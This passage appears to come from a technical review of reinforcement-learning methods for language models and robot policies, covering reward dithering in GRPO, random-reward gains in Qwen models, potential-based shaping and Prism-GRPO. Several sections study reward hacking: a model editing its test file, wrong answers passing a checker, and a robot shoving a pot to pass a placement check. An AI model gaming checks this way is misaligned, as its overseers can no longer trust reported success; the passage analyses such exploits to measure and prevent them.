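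Clipping changes how varied the answers are. The usual measure of this variety is entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more answers. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, entropy fell under random rewards with clipping and rose without it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that clipped training on random rewards lowers entropy across many families of models. It also reports that the limit on probability increases lowers entropy, while the limit on decreases raises it.

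*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* treats falling entropy as the consistent driver of training on random rewards, whereas Chen and colleagues saw accuracy improve both when entropy fell and when it rose.

Even without clipping, drift affects how varied a model's answers are. For a model that chooses between two answers, Chen and colleagues calculate that drift's small random updates lower entropy on average if the more likely answer has a probability below 82.4%, and raise it if the probability is higher.

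### Could drift uncover a rare exploit?

If a model almost never edits its test file, drift from reward noise might raise the probability of such an edit until one appears in a sampled group. The checker would reward the edit from then on, so noise would have led the model to an exploit without changing the objective.

No published experiment appears to have tested this hypothesis. Wei et al. and Chen et al. tracked accuracy, gradients and entropy, but did not count the wrong answers that the checker accepted.

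One reason to doubt the hypothesis is that, to a first approximation, drift raises an exploit's probability in some runs and lowers it in others, leaving the average unchanged. Suppose an exploit would turn up once per run on average, which gives it a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a run. If drift doubles its frequency in half of the runs and eliminates it in the rest, that chance falls to 43% on average. By this arithmetic, drift makes a rare exploit less likely to be discovered.

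The same calculation applies to rare correct answers, so it also counts against Wei and colleagues' suggestion that noise speeds up learning by encouraging exploration. But the calculation leaves out the smaller effects on entropy. In a confident model trained without clipping, those effects shift some probability towards rarer answers, and clipping works against them. Experiments are needed to show which effect is larger, and *Countdown-Code* would suit them well because its exploits are known and easy to count. A researcher could train the same model with and without fresh noise and record when it first edits the target and how often it does so afterwards.

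### The propositions behind reward dithering

Wei and colleagues support their method with three propositions. In Proposition 6.1, they prove that adding Gaussian noise to the reward leaves the gradient unchanged on average. The proof applies the earlier averaging argument to the gradient, and it is correct for the plain average reward.

The proof leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which the noise also affects. In a group with both passes and failures, noise usually increases the standard deviation and so shrinks the advantages. The noise doesn't favour any passing answer over another, or any failing answer over another, so when it is modest, the average update still points away from the failures and towards the passes, and only its size changes. Wei and colleagues used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.029 in their main experiments, which shrinks the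 average update by roughly 0.4% when one answer in eight passes. At a standard deviation of 0.29, which they found too large, the update shrinks by about 25% with one pass in eight and by 13% with an even split. Strong noise therefore undoes part of the extra weight that GRPO gives to rare successes.

Proposition 6.1 is also hard to reconcile with Wei and colleagues' description of the gradients in same-outcome groups as "informative". These gradients are no longer zero, but they average to zero, and the noise that produces them is independent of the answers. Wei and colleagues also suggest that dithering helps by giving varied rewards to answers that partly meet the criteria, but the added noise varies just as much for answers that meet none of them.

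Proposition 6.2 gives the variance that the noise adds to the gradient estimate. If τ is the standard deviation of the noise, the added variance for a single answer is

$$\tau^2 \, \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \rVert^2\big]$$

The expression after τ² measures how strongly the model's parameters affect the probability of its own answers. The formula is right for plain rewards, but the proof doesn't show that more variance speeds up learning. Researchers normally consider such variance undesirable. Bay and Yearick note that subtracting a baseline, as GRPO does with the group's mean, preserves the gradient while reducing its variance. Wei and colleagues argue that the added variance helps training move through flat regions and past unstable ones, but this is an interpretation, not part of the proof. A plot in which the gradient no longer vanishes is weak evidence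 for this interpretation, since random updates also have a nonzero size.

They add that adjusting τ controls the amount of gradient noise. It does not do so in a same-outcome group under GRPO, because the scale of the noise cancels out. This allows a rough test of whether drift in such groups explains the benefits of dithering. If it did, noise with a standard deviation of 0.006 should work about as well as noise with a standard deviation of 0.029, but Wei and colleagues report that it helped less.

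Proposition 6.3 contains the claim about speed. Wei and colleagues take the two theorems of Razin and colleagues on reward variance and training time, and replace the reward variance V with V + τ²:

$$\Omega\big((V+\tau^2)^{-1/3}\big) \;\le\; t_\gamma \;\le\; O\big(1/q\big)$$

As before, t_γ is the time until the average true reward has risen by γ, and q is the starting probability of a sufficiently good answer. Neither bound follows for dithered rewards.

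The lower bound depends on how much the reward differs between answers. Fresh noise adds τ² to the total variance of the observed rewards but does not change the differences between the answers' average rewards. Razin and colleagues assume exact gradients, in which the noise has averaged out, so training would follow the same path and take the same time with or without noise. The bound therefore cannot include τ². Dithering increases the variance of gradient estimates. Razin and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing this with reward variance.

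Even if τ² did belong there, it would explain little. For a prompt with a 1% success rate, V is 0.0099, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.029 adds 0.0008, which would reduce the minimum time by less than 3%. Wei and colleagues report reaching similar performance in about a tenth of the training steps, but reducing the minimum time tenfold would require a thousandfold increase in variance. On prompts where success is extremely rare, the formula would give a larger reduction in the minimum time, but training would not necessarily be faster.

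The upper bound relies on treating an existence theorem as a general rule. The theorem holds for a reward specially constructed to single out one good answer, and adding random numbers to a pass/fail reward does not produce such a reward. Razin and colleagues state that the theorem does not imply that accurate rewards are inherently bad for training, since at almost any level of accuracy some rewards work well and others badly. Wei and colleagues write in their proof that an inaccurate reward can make learning faster "in some cases", but their proposition omits that condition.

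Nor does dithering make the reward inaccurate in a way that matters. For Gaussian noise to reverse a pass and a fail, the failing answer's noise must exceed the passing answer's by more than 1. The probability of this is

$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{1}{\tau\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At τ = 0.29 it is about 0.7%, and at τ = 0.029 it is below 10⁻¹³⁰, so a reversal would practically never happen. With uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05, a reversal is impossible.

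Faint continuous noise only breaks ties, putting equally good answers in a random order. The definition of accuracy used by Razin and colleagues counts each broken tie as an error. If the model succeeds 10% of the time, two of its answers have the same outcome in 82% of cases, so even the faintest continuous noise cuts the accuracy from 100% to 18%.

None of this shows that reward dithering fails in practice. It shows that the propositions do not explain why it would work.

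### Potential-based shaping

Older theory deals with intermediate rewards, which a trainer gives for progress before the task is finished. If they are chosen carelessly, a learner can exploit them instead of finishing the task. In a well-known case, a simulated cyclist earned rewards for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in loops, collecting the reward again on every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add such rewards without changing which policy is best. The trainer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which usually expresses how promising the state looks. (This Φ is unrelated to the normal distribution above.) Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

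$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ, the discount factor, sets how much less a reward counts when it comes one step later. Without discounting, γ is 1, and a cyclist who returns to the starting point gives back everything gained on the way. Ng and colleagues proved that this form of extra reward preserves the best policy, and that no other form can guarantee this without knowledge of the environment.

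For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text written so far. Without discounting, the extra rewards over an answer of N steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The starting potential Φ(s₀) depends only on the prompt. The final potential Φ(s_N) depends on the finished answer, and it can cause trouble.

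*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the shaped rewards for reaching them are 1,000 and 110, so the learner prefers the ending with no true reward. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this. Setting only the last extra reward to zero would not be enough, because the same imbalance could occur one step earlier.

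If the final potential is zero, every answer to a prompt receives the same total extra reward, −Φ(s₀). Suppose the prompt has a potential of 0.2. One answer passes through potentials of 0.5 and 0.3 before ending at 0, and earns +0.3, −0.2 and −0.3. Another reaches 0.9 before ending at 0, and earns +0.7 and −0.9. Both totals are −0.2. If GRPO gives each answer one advantage based on its total reward, subtracting the group's mean removes this constant, which also leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The updates are then identical to those without shaping, so a group in which every answer fails still produces no signal.

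Shaping therefore neither adds exploits to whole-answer GRPO nor speeds up its learning. More generally, a reward that scores some failed answers higher than others on average must add different amounts to them, so the guarantee no longer covers it. Such a reward need not be harmful if the failures it favours lead towards correct answers.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a method that does not meet the condition on the final potential. The potential is a learned score of the model's reasoning, set to zero for the prompt but kept for the finished answer, so the total extra reward is the learned score itself. The paper presents this change as preserving the best policy, but by Grześ's calculation the guarantee does not apply. Correct answers may still rank above wrong ones, depending on how the score enters the final reward, but the ranking among equally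 correct answers now follows the learned score, including its mistakes.

*HarnessMDP* (2026), on training a controller for language-model agents, requires the final potential to be zero and proves that bonuses for particular patterns of action can change the best policy. Its experiments set every potential to zero and reward only the quality of the final result.

Shaping can still help algorithms that assign credit to individual steps. If an algorithm credits each token only with the rewards that come after it, a token written in state s receives the final reward minus Φ(s), so the same success counts for more if the text so far looked unpromising. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes this as redistributing information about the final result over the tokens. It proposes using a network that predicts the remaining length of an answer as the potential, and recommends keeping that network fixed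 during training because the standard guarantee does not directly cover a changing potential. Grześ, however, cites earlier work that allows the potential to change under mild conditions.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms store Q-values, which estimate the total future reward after taking a given action in a given state. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them that has the potential added to its initial Q-values. Shaping therefore helps by giving the learner a better initial guess about which states are promising. GRPO stores no such estimates, so it cannot benefit in this way. Proximal Policy Optimization does have a comparable estimate, in the second network that GRPO removed.

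## Experiments that add random noise to rewards

Experiments with reward dithering seem to show that fresh noise greatly speeds up learning, though theory gives little reason to expect this. Wei and colleagues, who published the method at NeurIPS 2025, claim that it matches plain GRPO in about a tenth of the training steps and ends about 4% ahead after equal training. They tested it on six open models with three to eight billion parameters.

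### How reward dithering works

The method adds one step to GRPO's training loop. After scoring a group of answers with the usual rules, the trainer draws a separate random number for each answer and adds it to its score. The number comes from either a uniform distribution between −a and a or a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation a/√3. The trainer then computes the advantages from the noisy scores and updates the model as usual.

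Uniform noise between −a and a also has a standard deviation of a/√3, so the two kinds of noise are equally strong. The main experiments used a = 0.05, which gives a standard deviation of 0.029. The published code multiplies the noise by the size of the reward. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, a correct answer earns 2 points, so uniform noise on that part of the reward ranges from −0.1 to 0.1.

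The GSM8K reward is the sum of five parts, one for correctness and four for features such as an integer answer and the required layout. One layout part gives 0.125 for each of four markers that appears exactly once, and subtracts 0.001 for each extra character after the last marker. Two wrong answers can therefore get different scores even without noise. The correctness check seems to compare only the first run of digits, in which case 18.7 would pass when the right answer is 18. That loophole is hard to exploit because the model still has to find the 18.

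Wei and colleagues trained with LoRA, which leaves the original network fixed and trains small matrices added to it. Each run used a single graphics processor and sampled only four answers per prompt. The main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already solved 85% of GSM8K before training. If it had that success rate on every problem, all four answers would be correct in 52% of groups and wrong in almost none. A mix of easy and hard problems would produce even more groups whose answers were all correct or all wrong. Wei and colleagues explain slow learning by saying that nearly every early answer fails, which doesn't fit this model's high starting accuracy.

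### Speed and final accuracy

Besides GSM8K, they used MATH, a harder set of competition problems, and Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. For Geometry3K, they trained a version of Qwen that accepts images. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly. Where there are two numbers, they are for the two kinds of noise.

| Test set (questions) | Untrained | GRPO, 1,000 steps | GRPO, 9,000 steps | Dithering, 1,000 steps | Dithering, 9,000 steps |
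|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (1,319) | 84.91 | 85.70 | 89.07 | 89.02–89.16 | 90.46–90.76 |
| MATH (5,003) | 39 | 47.86 | 48.01 | 49.78–50.02 | 51.96–52.55 |
| Geometry3K (601) | 40.43 | 40.60 | 43.10 | 43.37–43.67 | 44.36–44.67 |

On all three test sets, models trained for 1,000 steps with dithering did about as well as or better than models trained for 9,000 steps without it. But the evidence of faster learning is clear only on GSM8K, where plain GRPO improved slowly throughout training. It gained 0.8 points in the first 1,000 steps, while GRPO with dithering gained more than 4.

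On MATH, plain GRPO made 98% of its total gain in the first 1,000 steps, reached 49.46% accuracy after 2,000 and then fell back. It reached its final accuracy long before step 9,000, so a comparison with that step greatly exaggerates the speed-up from dithering. Dithering did reach a higher final accuracy on MATH. On Geometry3K, plain GRPO was at 42.93% after 2,000 steps, fell below the untrained model at 3,000 and recovered by 9,000, while accuracy with dithering was much steadier.

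The final gains are 1.69 points on GSM8K, 4.54 on MATH and 1.57 on Geometry3K. They average 2.6 points, so the 4% gain reported in the abstract is closer to the MATH result than to the average. The Geometry3K gain is about nine questions and could easily be due to chance, because a score of 44% on 601 questions has a standard error of two points. The GSM8K gain is about 22 questions, or roughly 1.4 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. The MATH gain is about 227 questions, far too many to be explained by the choice of test questions.

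Training is also random, so a second run with another seed might give a different result. Wei and colleagues report one number per setting, with no seeds, repeated runs or error bars in the main text or appendices. The tables also contain some mistakes. Wei and colleagues attribute the 90.76% on GSM8K to Gaussian noise in the main text but to uniform noise in the appendix. Several dithered runs have exactly the same accuracy at three or four successive checkpoints, which is unusual for a model still in training.

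### How much noise, and when

Wei and colleagues varied the strength of the noise on GSM8K:

| Noise setting a | Gaussian, 1,000 steps | Gaussian, 9,000 steps | Uniform, 1,000 steps | Uniform, 9,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain GRPO) | 85.70 | 89.07 | 85.70 | 89.07 |
| 0.01 | 85.97 | 89.54 | 85.67 | 89.09 |
| 0.02 | 86.40 | 90.14 | 85.44 | 89.53 |
| 0.05 | 89.02 | 90.46 | 89.16 | 90.76 |
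| 0.1 | 87.64 | 90.07 | 88.17 | 89.61 |
| 0.3 | 87.87 | 89.46 | 87.49 | 88.78 |
| 0.5 | 86.81 | 88.95 | 86.73 | 87.87 |

This table is probably the best evidence for the method. The four runs with the weakest noise are nearly repeats of plain GRPO, and they scored between 85.4% and 86.4% after 1,000 steps, so the plain run's 85.70% was probably not low by chance. Both kinds of noise beat it by more than three points at a = 0.05. By 9,000 steps, the score with the strongest noise had fallen below plain GRPO's.

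The size of the best result is less certain. Wei and colleagues report only test scores for comparing the six noise settings, and picking the best setting on the test questions overstates its performance. They give a single learning rate and group size for GRPO, so the baseline had no similar search. A larger group might have closed part of the gap. With 16 answers per group instead of four, the share of groups whose answers all succeed or all fail would drop from 52% to 7% at an 85% success rate.

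They also tried eight schedules that change the strength of the noise during training. The best, a reversed cosine, finished at 91.84%, and the others between 89.46% and 90.23%. All eight finished above plain GRPO, but they were all compared with the same baseline run, so they aren't eight independent confirmations. The reversed cosine run lost more than a point between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and regained it by step 3,000, which gives some idea of how much these scores fluctuate.

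### Is dithering fixing what it claims to fix?

Three further experiments test whether the benefit comes from repairing the defects of a discrete reward.

In one experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the rules with a reward model that gives continuous scores between 0 and 1. Adding noise then made almost no difference: after 9,000 steps, accuracy was 88.21% without noise and 88.12% or 88.63% with it. They conclude that adding noise, or dithering, helps specifically with discrete rewards. But the same runs are weak evidence against their broader argument that discrete rewards slow learning. If that were true, the continuous reward should have been faster, but it reached 85.03% after 1,000 steps, compared with 85.70% for the rules. The evidence is weak because the reward model was trained on human preferences and may have scored arithmetic poorly.

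Another experiment compared dithering with two remedies for unstable gradients. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each parameter update (and is separate from GRPO's clipping of probabilities), reached 88.57%. Dynamic sampling, which replaces same-outcome groups, reached 88.01%. The baseline row in the appendix's table for this experiment is a copy of the reward-model results, so the comparison here uses the plain run, which reached 89.07%. Neither remedy improved on it. If same-outcome groups were holding plain GRPO back, replacing them should have helped. Wei and colleagues respond that dynamic sampling doesn't fix exploding gradients, but gradient clipping didn't help either.

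Finally, adding dithering to other algorithms raised DAPO from 87.52% to 89.34% and Dr. GRPO from 86.13% to 87.69%. The DAPO result is hard to interpret because DAPO already filters out groups with identical rewards. If the filter receives the noisy rewards, as it would with the published code, no two rewards are ever identical, so dithering would have disabled the filter, which is one of DAPO's main features.

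Dr. GRPO is a better test of the mechanism because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small noise in a same-outcome group produces only a small update. Dithering still gained 1.8 points under Dr. GRPO after 1,000 steps, about half of its early gain under GRPO. If the effect is real, random updates in same-outcome groups probably don't account for all of it, and nobody has convincingly explained the rest.

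### Random rewards that improve Qwen

A separate finding complicates any experiment that adds noise to rewards for Qwen models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on deliberately worsened rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

| Reward for each answer | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
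|---|---|
| 1 if correct | 29.1 |
| 1 if it matches the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| 1 if it matches a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| 1 or 0 by coin flip | 21.4 |
| 1 if it contains a non-empty answer box | 13.8 |

The coin flips contain no information about the answers, but they produced almost three quarters as much gain as correct rewards. Rewarding 70%, 50%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers at random led to gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. Rewarding none had no effect because every advantage was zero.

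Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to a behavior they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right in 60.9% of answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%.

To check that code was a cause of the gains, the researchers made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its accuracy by 15 points but cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, even a meaningless prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt.

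Random rewards did not help the other model families tested. Llama and OLMo models, with or without instruction tuning, scored about the same or got worse. Results also varied within the Qwen family. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model improved later and less, and for the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, Shao and colleagues report clear gains only from non-random rewards. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

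### The dispute over the cause

In the first version of their paper, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work but suspected that clipping favoured behaviours the model already had. When they removed clipping in three ways, random rewards no longer gave a robust improvement over 650 steps. They gave clipping as the explanation in their February 2026 revision.

Chen and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from similar experiments, in which accuracy often rose without clipping. The results conflict less than the conclusions do, because Shao and colleagues also found that runs without clipping varied widely between seeds and sometimes reached high accuracy by chance.

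Random rewards might improve scores merely by bringing out memorised solutions. Chen and colleagues describe work by Wu and colleagues (2025), who found signs that Qwen-Math models had seen MATH-500 problems during their original training. Chen and colleagues argue against this explanation with a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before its gradients exploded. It also improved with clipping. This shows that the effect isn't confined to Qwen. But they note that both the Llama model and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so the experiment can't show that random rewards work without contamination.

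Their own explanation is that strong models lose less when rewards are random. If a group of G answers contains c correct ones, they calculate that random rewards destroy, on average, an amount of useful advantage equal to

$$\frac{c\,(G-c)}{G}$$

With G = 16, the amount lost is 4 when half the answers are correct and 1.75 when either 14 or two are correct, so the formula by itself doesn't favour strong models over weak ones. Correct rewards would have supplied exactly the amount lost. The formula therefore measures how much signal a random reward lacks, and something else must explain why accuracy goes up.

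Other critics doubt the size of the gains. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues (2025) attributed the gains to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation, and found that random rewards sometimes made models worse. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

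The most informative later study is *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It used newly generated arithmetic problems, which a model can't have memorised, and two public snapshots of OLMo-2. One snapshot came from the end of general pretraining and the other from shortly afterwards, when the training data had shifted towards selected, task-focused text. Both then trained on exactly the same stored answers and random rewards.

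With answers from the earlier snapshot, that snapshot gained 0.6 points on average over 16 runs, and the later one gained 4.5. With answers from the later snapshot, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. The answers and rewards were identical in each comparison, so the difference must come from the model being trained. This counts against explanations based only on how many correct answers the model produces.

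Another experiment replaced every question's text with random tokens. One later snapshot still improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems if the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Without the instruction, it never scored above 23%. Random rewards can apparently bring out an ability the model already has, even when there is no problem to solve, as long as the prompt indicates the right kind of task.

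Individual runs varied widely around these averages. In the group of 16 runs with a mean gain of 4.5 points, the best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, a gain of 66.5 points, so the other 15 must have gained an average of only about 0.4 points. A researcher who trained the model only once would most likely have concluded that random rewards do nothing, but could also have happened on the best run and reported a very large improvement.

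### What this means for dithering

Dithering adds a small amount of noise to a correct reward, which is very different from training on random rewards. The baseline, plain GRPO, would also bring out any latent ability in Qwen, so a fair comparison between the two should cancel that part of the gain. Noise might still bring the ability out sooner, in which case the speed-up would depend on the model's original training and might not appear in other models. The variation between Mao and colleagues' runs is also a reason for caution, although their rewards were entirely random and runs with a correct reward should vary less.

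Wei and colleagues knew of the problem with Qwen and also trained four models from other families on GSM8K:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO, 9,000 steps | Dithering, 1,000 steps | Dithering, 9,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.62 | 74.04 | 74.30–74.81 | 76.25–76.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.05 | 82.12 | 83.80–83.81 | 84.12–84.92 |
| Ministral-8B | 82.34 | 83.70 | 85.24–85.39 | 86.12–87.23 |
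| Mistral-7B | 53.68 | 59.14 | 58.25–58.57 | 61.76–62.07 |

These runs address much of the worry. The two Llama models are the same instruction-tuned ones that did not improve when trained on random rewards in *Spurious Rewards*, and with dithering both finished more than two points above plain GRPO. On each of the four models, the better dithered run beat plain GRPO by 2.2 to 3.5 points, a larger gain than on Qwen. No single gain is conclusive, but four gains of this size would rarely occur by chance.

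The evidence for the speed claim is weaker. After 1,000 steps, Mistral-7B with dithering was still behind plain GRPO's final score, and it needed about 4,000 steps to pass it. Plain GRPO improved Llama-3.2-3B by only 0.42 points in 9,000 steps, or about six questions, so beating it in a tenth of the time isn't much of an achievement. The baseline's settings may not have suited the model.

The experiment lacks a control that would take little compute. In the ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues advise researchers to include a run with uninformative rewards as a diagnostic. In this experiment, that run would keep the layout rewards and the noise but remove the reward for correctness. If accuracy on GSM8K still rose quickly, the early gains would have little to do with learning from correct answers.

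### Replications and related experiments

No independent group appears to have published a replication of reward dithering, though a less prominent one may exist. Wider evidence on random errors in rewards doesn't suggest that they speed up learning. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. Those errors usually flip a pass to a fail or the reverse, which weakens the signal far more than dithering does, so their conclusion is compatible with the speed-up reported for dithering.

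Other methods add noise to the model's inputs or internal state instead of its rewards. *NoisyGRPO* (2025) adds it to the training images of a vision-language model. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) adds it to the network's internal state before half of the answers in each group, and reduces it to zero over the course of training. This noise changes which answers the model produces, so the group may include solutions that would not otherwise have come up. Noise added to a reward can't diversify that group because the answers are already finished. These methods therefore encourage exploration more directly than dithering, but they don't replicate it. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* also compares the methods question by question and tests the differences for statistical significance, which would have been useful for dithering.

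### Hacking was not measured

Wei and colleagues did not count the wrong answers that earned reward, so their experiments can't show whether the rule-based reward still resists hacking under noise. No study from 2026 seems to have both added fresh noise to rewards and counted such answers.

The tasks would have revealed little about reward hacking anyway. A school mathematics problem with a fixed answer has no test file to edit and no target to change. The easiest points to earn without solving the problem are for layout, and these cancel out in the advantages once every answer has the right layout. Finding no hacking on GSM8K would therefore provide almost no evidence about hacking on programming tasks with weak tests.

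Plain GRPO and dithering both reached high training rewards after 1,000 steps, but the dithered model did better on the test questions. Wei and colleagues attribute this to better generalisation. The same pattern would appear if the plain run had earned more of its reward from layout and less from correct answers, which would be a mild form of reward hacking. Plotting the five parts of the reward separately would show whether this happened.

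Rising test accuracy can't replace a direct measurement of reward hacking. The answer-box experiment rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for any non-empty answer box, so the model could earn full reward with wrong answers. Its accuracy still rose by 13.8 points because training happened to strengthen a useful habit. Someone who looked only at test accuracy would have mistaken one of the easiest rewards to exploit for a good one.

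## Experiments that add a graded score to pass/fail rewards

A robotics experiment measured learning speed and, unlike the dithering experiments, also counted cheating. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, trained vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. They added a graded score to the usual pass/fail reward, then tracked how many simulated attempts training needed and how often the robot passed the checker by a shortcut. Simulation took 8 to 12 hours of a 12- to 16-hour training run, so discarding same-outcome groups wastes a lot of time.

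### How Prism-GRPO scores an attempt

Each attempt earns

$$R = \text{success} + \lambda\,q, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

where success is 1 or 0, q is a quality score between 0 and 1, and the weight λ is 0.2 in the main experiments. Failures therefore earn between 0 and 0.2, and successes between 1 and 1.2. As long as λ is below 1, the worst success outranks the best failure.

The quality score depends on the hardest knock the robot gives to any object it isn't supposed to handle. An attempt with no such knock scores 1, and harder knocks lower the score until it reaches 0 at a threshold. Deng and colleagues set the threshold for each task based on the starting model's behaviour and kept it fixed during training.

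Deng and colleagues compute advantages with RLOO, which leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the quality score's influence stays small. In a group where every attempt fails, no advantage can exceed 0.2 in absolute value. When they used GRPO's division, training was less stable and saved fewer attempts.

Any single success is guaranteed to outscore any single failure, but a policy that succeeds more often can still earn less on average. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time but always knocks hard into something earns 0.80, while one that succeeds 65% of the time without touching anything else earns 0.85. This makes the reward hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. In principle, a robot could also stand still and collect 0.2 every time, which would be the best score in any scene where all its real attempts fail.

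Deng and colleagues assume that this conflict doesn't arise, because changes that make the robot's movements cleaner also tend to make it succeed more often. As evidence, they compared repeated attempts at the same scenes. In 89.5% to 100% of scenes with both successes and failures, depending on the task, the successes were cleaner on average. But they measured this at the most successful checkpoint for each task, and a weak model early in training would gain the most from standing still.

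### How many attempts it saved

The four tasks were lifting a pot with both arms, placing a can beside a pot, passing a block from one arm to the other, and striking a block with a hammer. The baseline was GRPO with a pass/fail reward and dynamic sampling. Prism-GRPO matched the baseline's highest average success rate with 22% to 56% fewer attempts, counting discarded attempts. Each result is the average of five training runs.

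The largest saving was on the pot-lifting task. The baseline discarded 70% of its earliest attempts there and about 20% during the rest of training, compared with almost none and about 14% for Prism-GRPO. (Successes with equally perfect quality still tie.)

Keeping same-outcome groups from being discarded probably explains only part of the saving. After the early phase, lowering the discard rate from 20% to 14% reduces the attempts needed per update by only about 7%. When Deng and colleagues added the quality score only to same-outcome groups, the success rate was roughly half as high as when they added it to every group. The score apparently also helps in mixed groups, where it ranks successes against each other and failures against each other.

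With attempts per update fixed at 512, Prism-GRPO's advantage was largest with groups of 8, smaller with groups of 16 and almost gone with groups of 32, so same-outcome groups still matter. Someone who already trains with large groups would probably gain little from the method.

### Pushing the pot towards the can

In the can task, the robot is told to lift the can and place it beside the pot. The checker tests only where the objects end up, so the robot can pass by shoving the pot towards the can instead. Deng and colleagues counted a passing attempt as a shove if it moved the pot by at least 10 cm.

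| Training method | Shove rate in simulation, range over five runs | Shoves on a real robot | Clean successes on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail GRPO | 0.7–7.0% | 1 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| RL-ZVP | 0.6–20.0% | 5 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| Prism-GRPO | 0.6–1.3% | 0 of 25 | 6 of 25 |

RL-ZVP, which Le and colleagues proposed for language models in 2025, takes its extra signal from the model's uncertainty. It keeps the pass/fail reward but replaces the zero advantages that occur when all attempts in a group have the same outcome. If every attempt passes, it makes all their actions more likely, especially those the model was unsure about. If every attempt fails, it makes their actions less likely, with little effect on the uncertain ones.

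This could easily spread an exploit. Suppose all eight attempts in a group pass and three are shoves. Plain GRPO makes no update, while RL-ZVP reinforces the shoves along with the clean placements. RL-ZVP had the most cheating on this task but also a higher measured success rate than Prism-GRPO, so a researcher comparing only success rates would have preferred RL-ZVP.

Some runs with each method had almost no shoving, so the ranges overlap at the low end. The quality score helped by preventing the runs with a lot of shoving. With five runs per method, the upper ends of the ranges are rough estimates.

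Prism-GRPO discourages shoving only when the model also succeeds cleanly. Suppose a group contains four shoves with a quality of 0 and four clean successes with a quality of 1. A pass/fail reward gives no signal because all eight pass, but Prism-GRPO gives the clean successes an advantage of about +0.11 and the shoves about −0.11. If a group instead contains one shove and seven failures of average quality 0.5, the shove gets an advantage of +0.9, not much less than the +1.1 a clean success would get. Prism-GRPO would therefore still train a model to shove if it could pass no other way.

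The protection is also specific to this kind of exploit. The score penalises forceful contact with the wrong object, such as the pot, but not contact with the can, which the robot is supposed to handle. A robot that slid the can across the table instead of lifting it could pass the checker without a penalty, and the slide wouldn't be included in the shove count because the pot wouldn't move.

Deng and colleagues also tried other quality scores, including three measures of smooth movement, which saved 25% to 44% of attempts. But they tested these on the pot-lifting task, where this shortcut doesn't exist. Training with a smoothness score on the can task would show whether any sensible quality score discourages shoving or only one that penalises contact.

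### Random scores instead of quality

To test whether the quality score's content matters, Deng and colleagues replaced it with a new random number between 0 and 1 for each attempt. This is close to reward dithering, though at λ = 0.2 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.058, twice that in the main dithering experiments. The table shows how many fewer attempts each version needed to match the baseline.

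| Weight λ | Lifting the pot, quality score | Lifting the pot, random score | Placing the can, quality score | Placing the can, random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | never matched | 41% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 49% | never matched | 48% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 45% | never matched | 41% | never matched |
| 1 | 25% | never matched | 3% | never matched |
| 2 | 53% | never matched | never matched | never matched |

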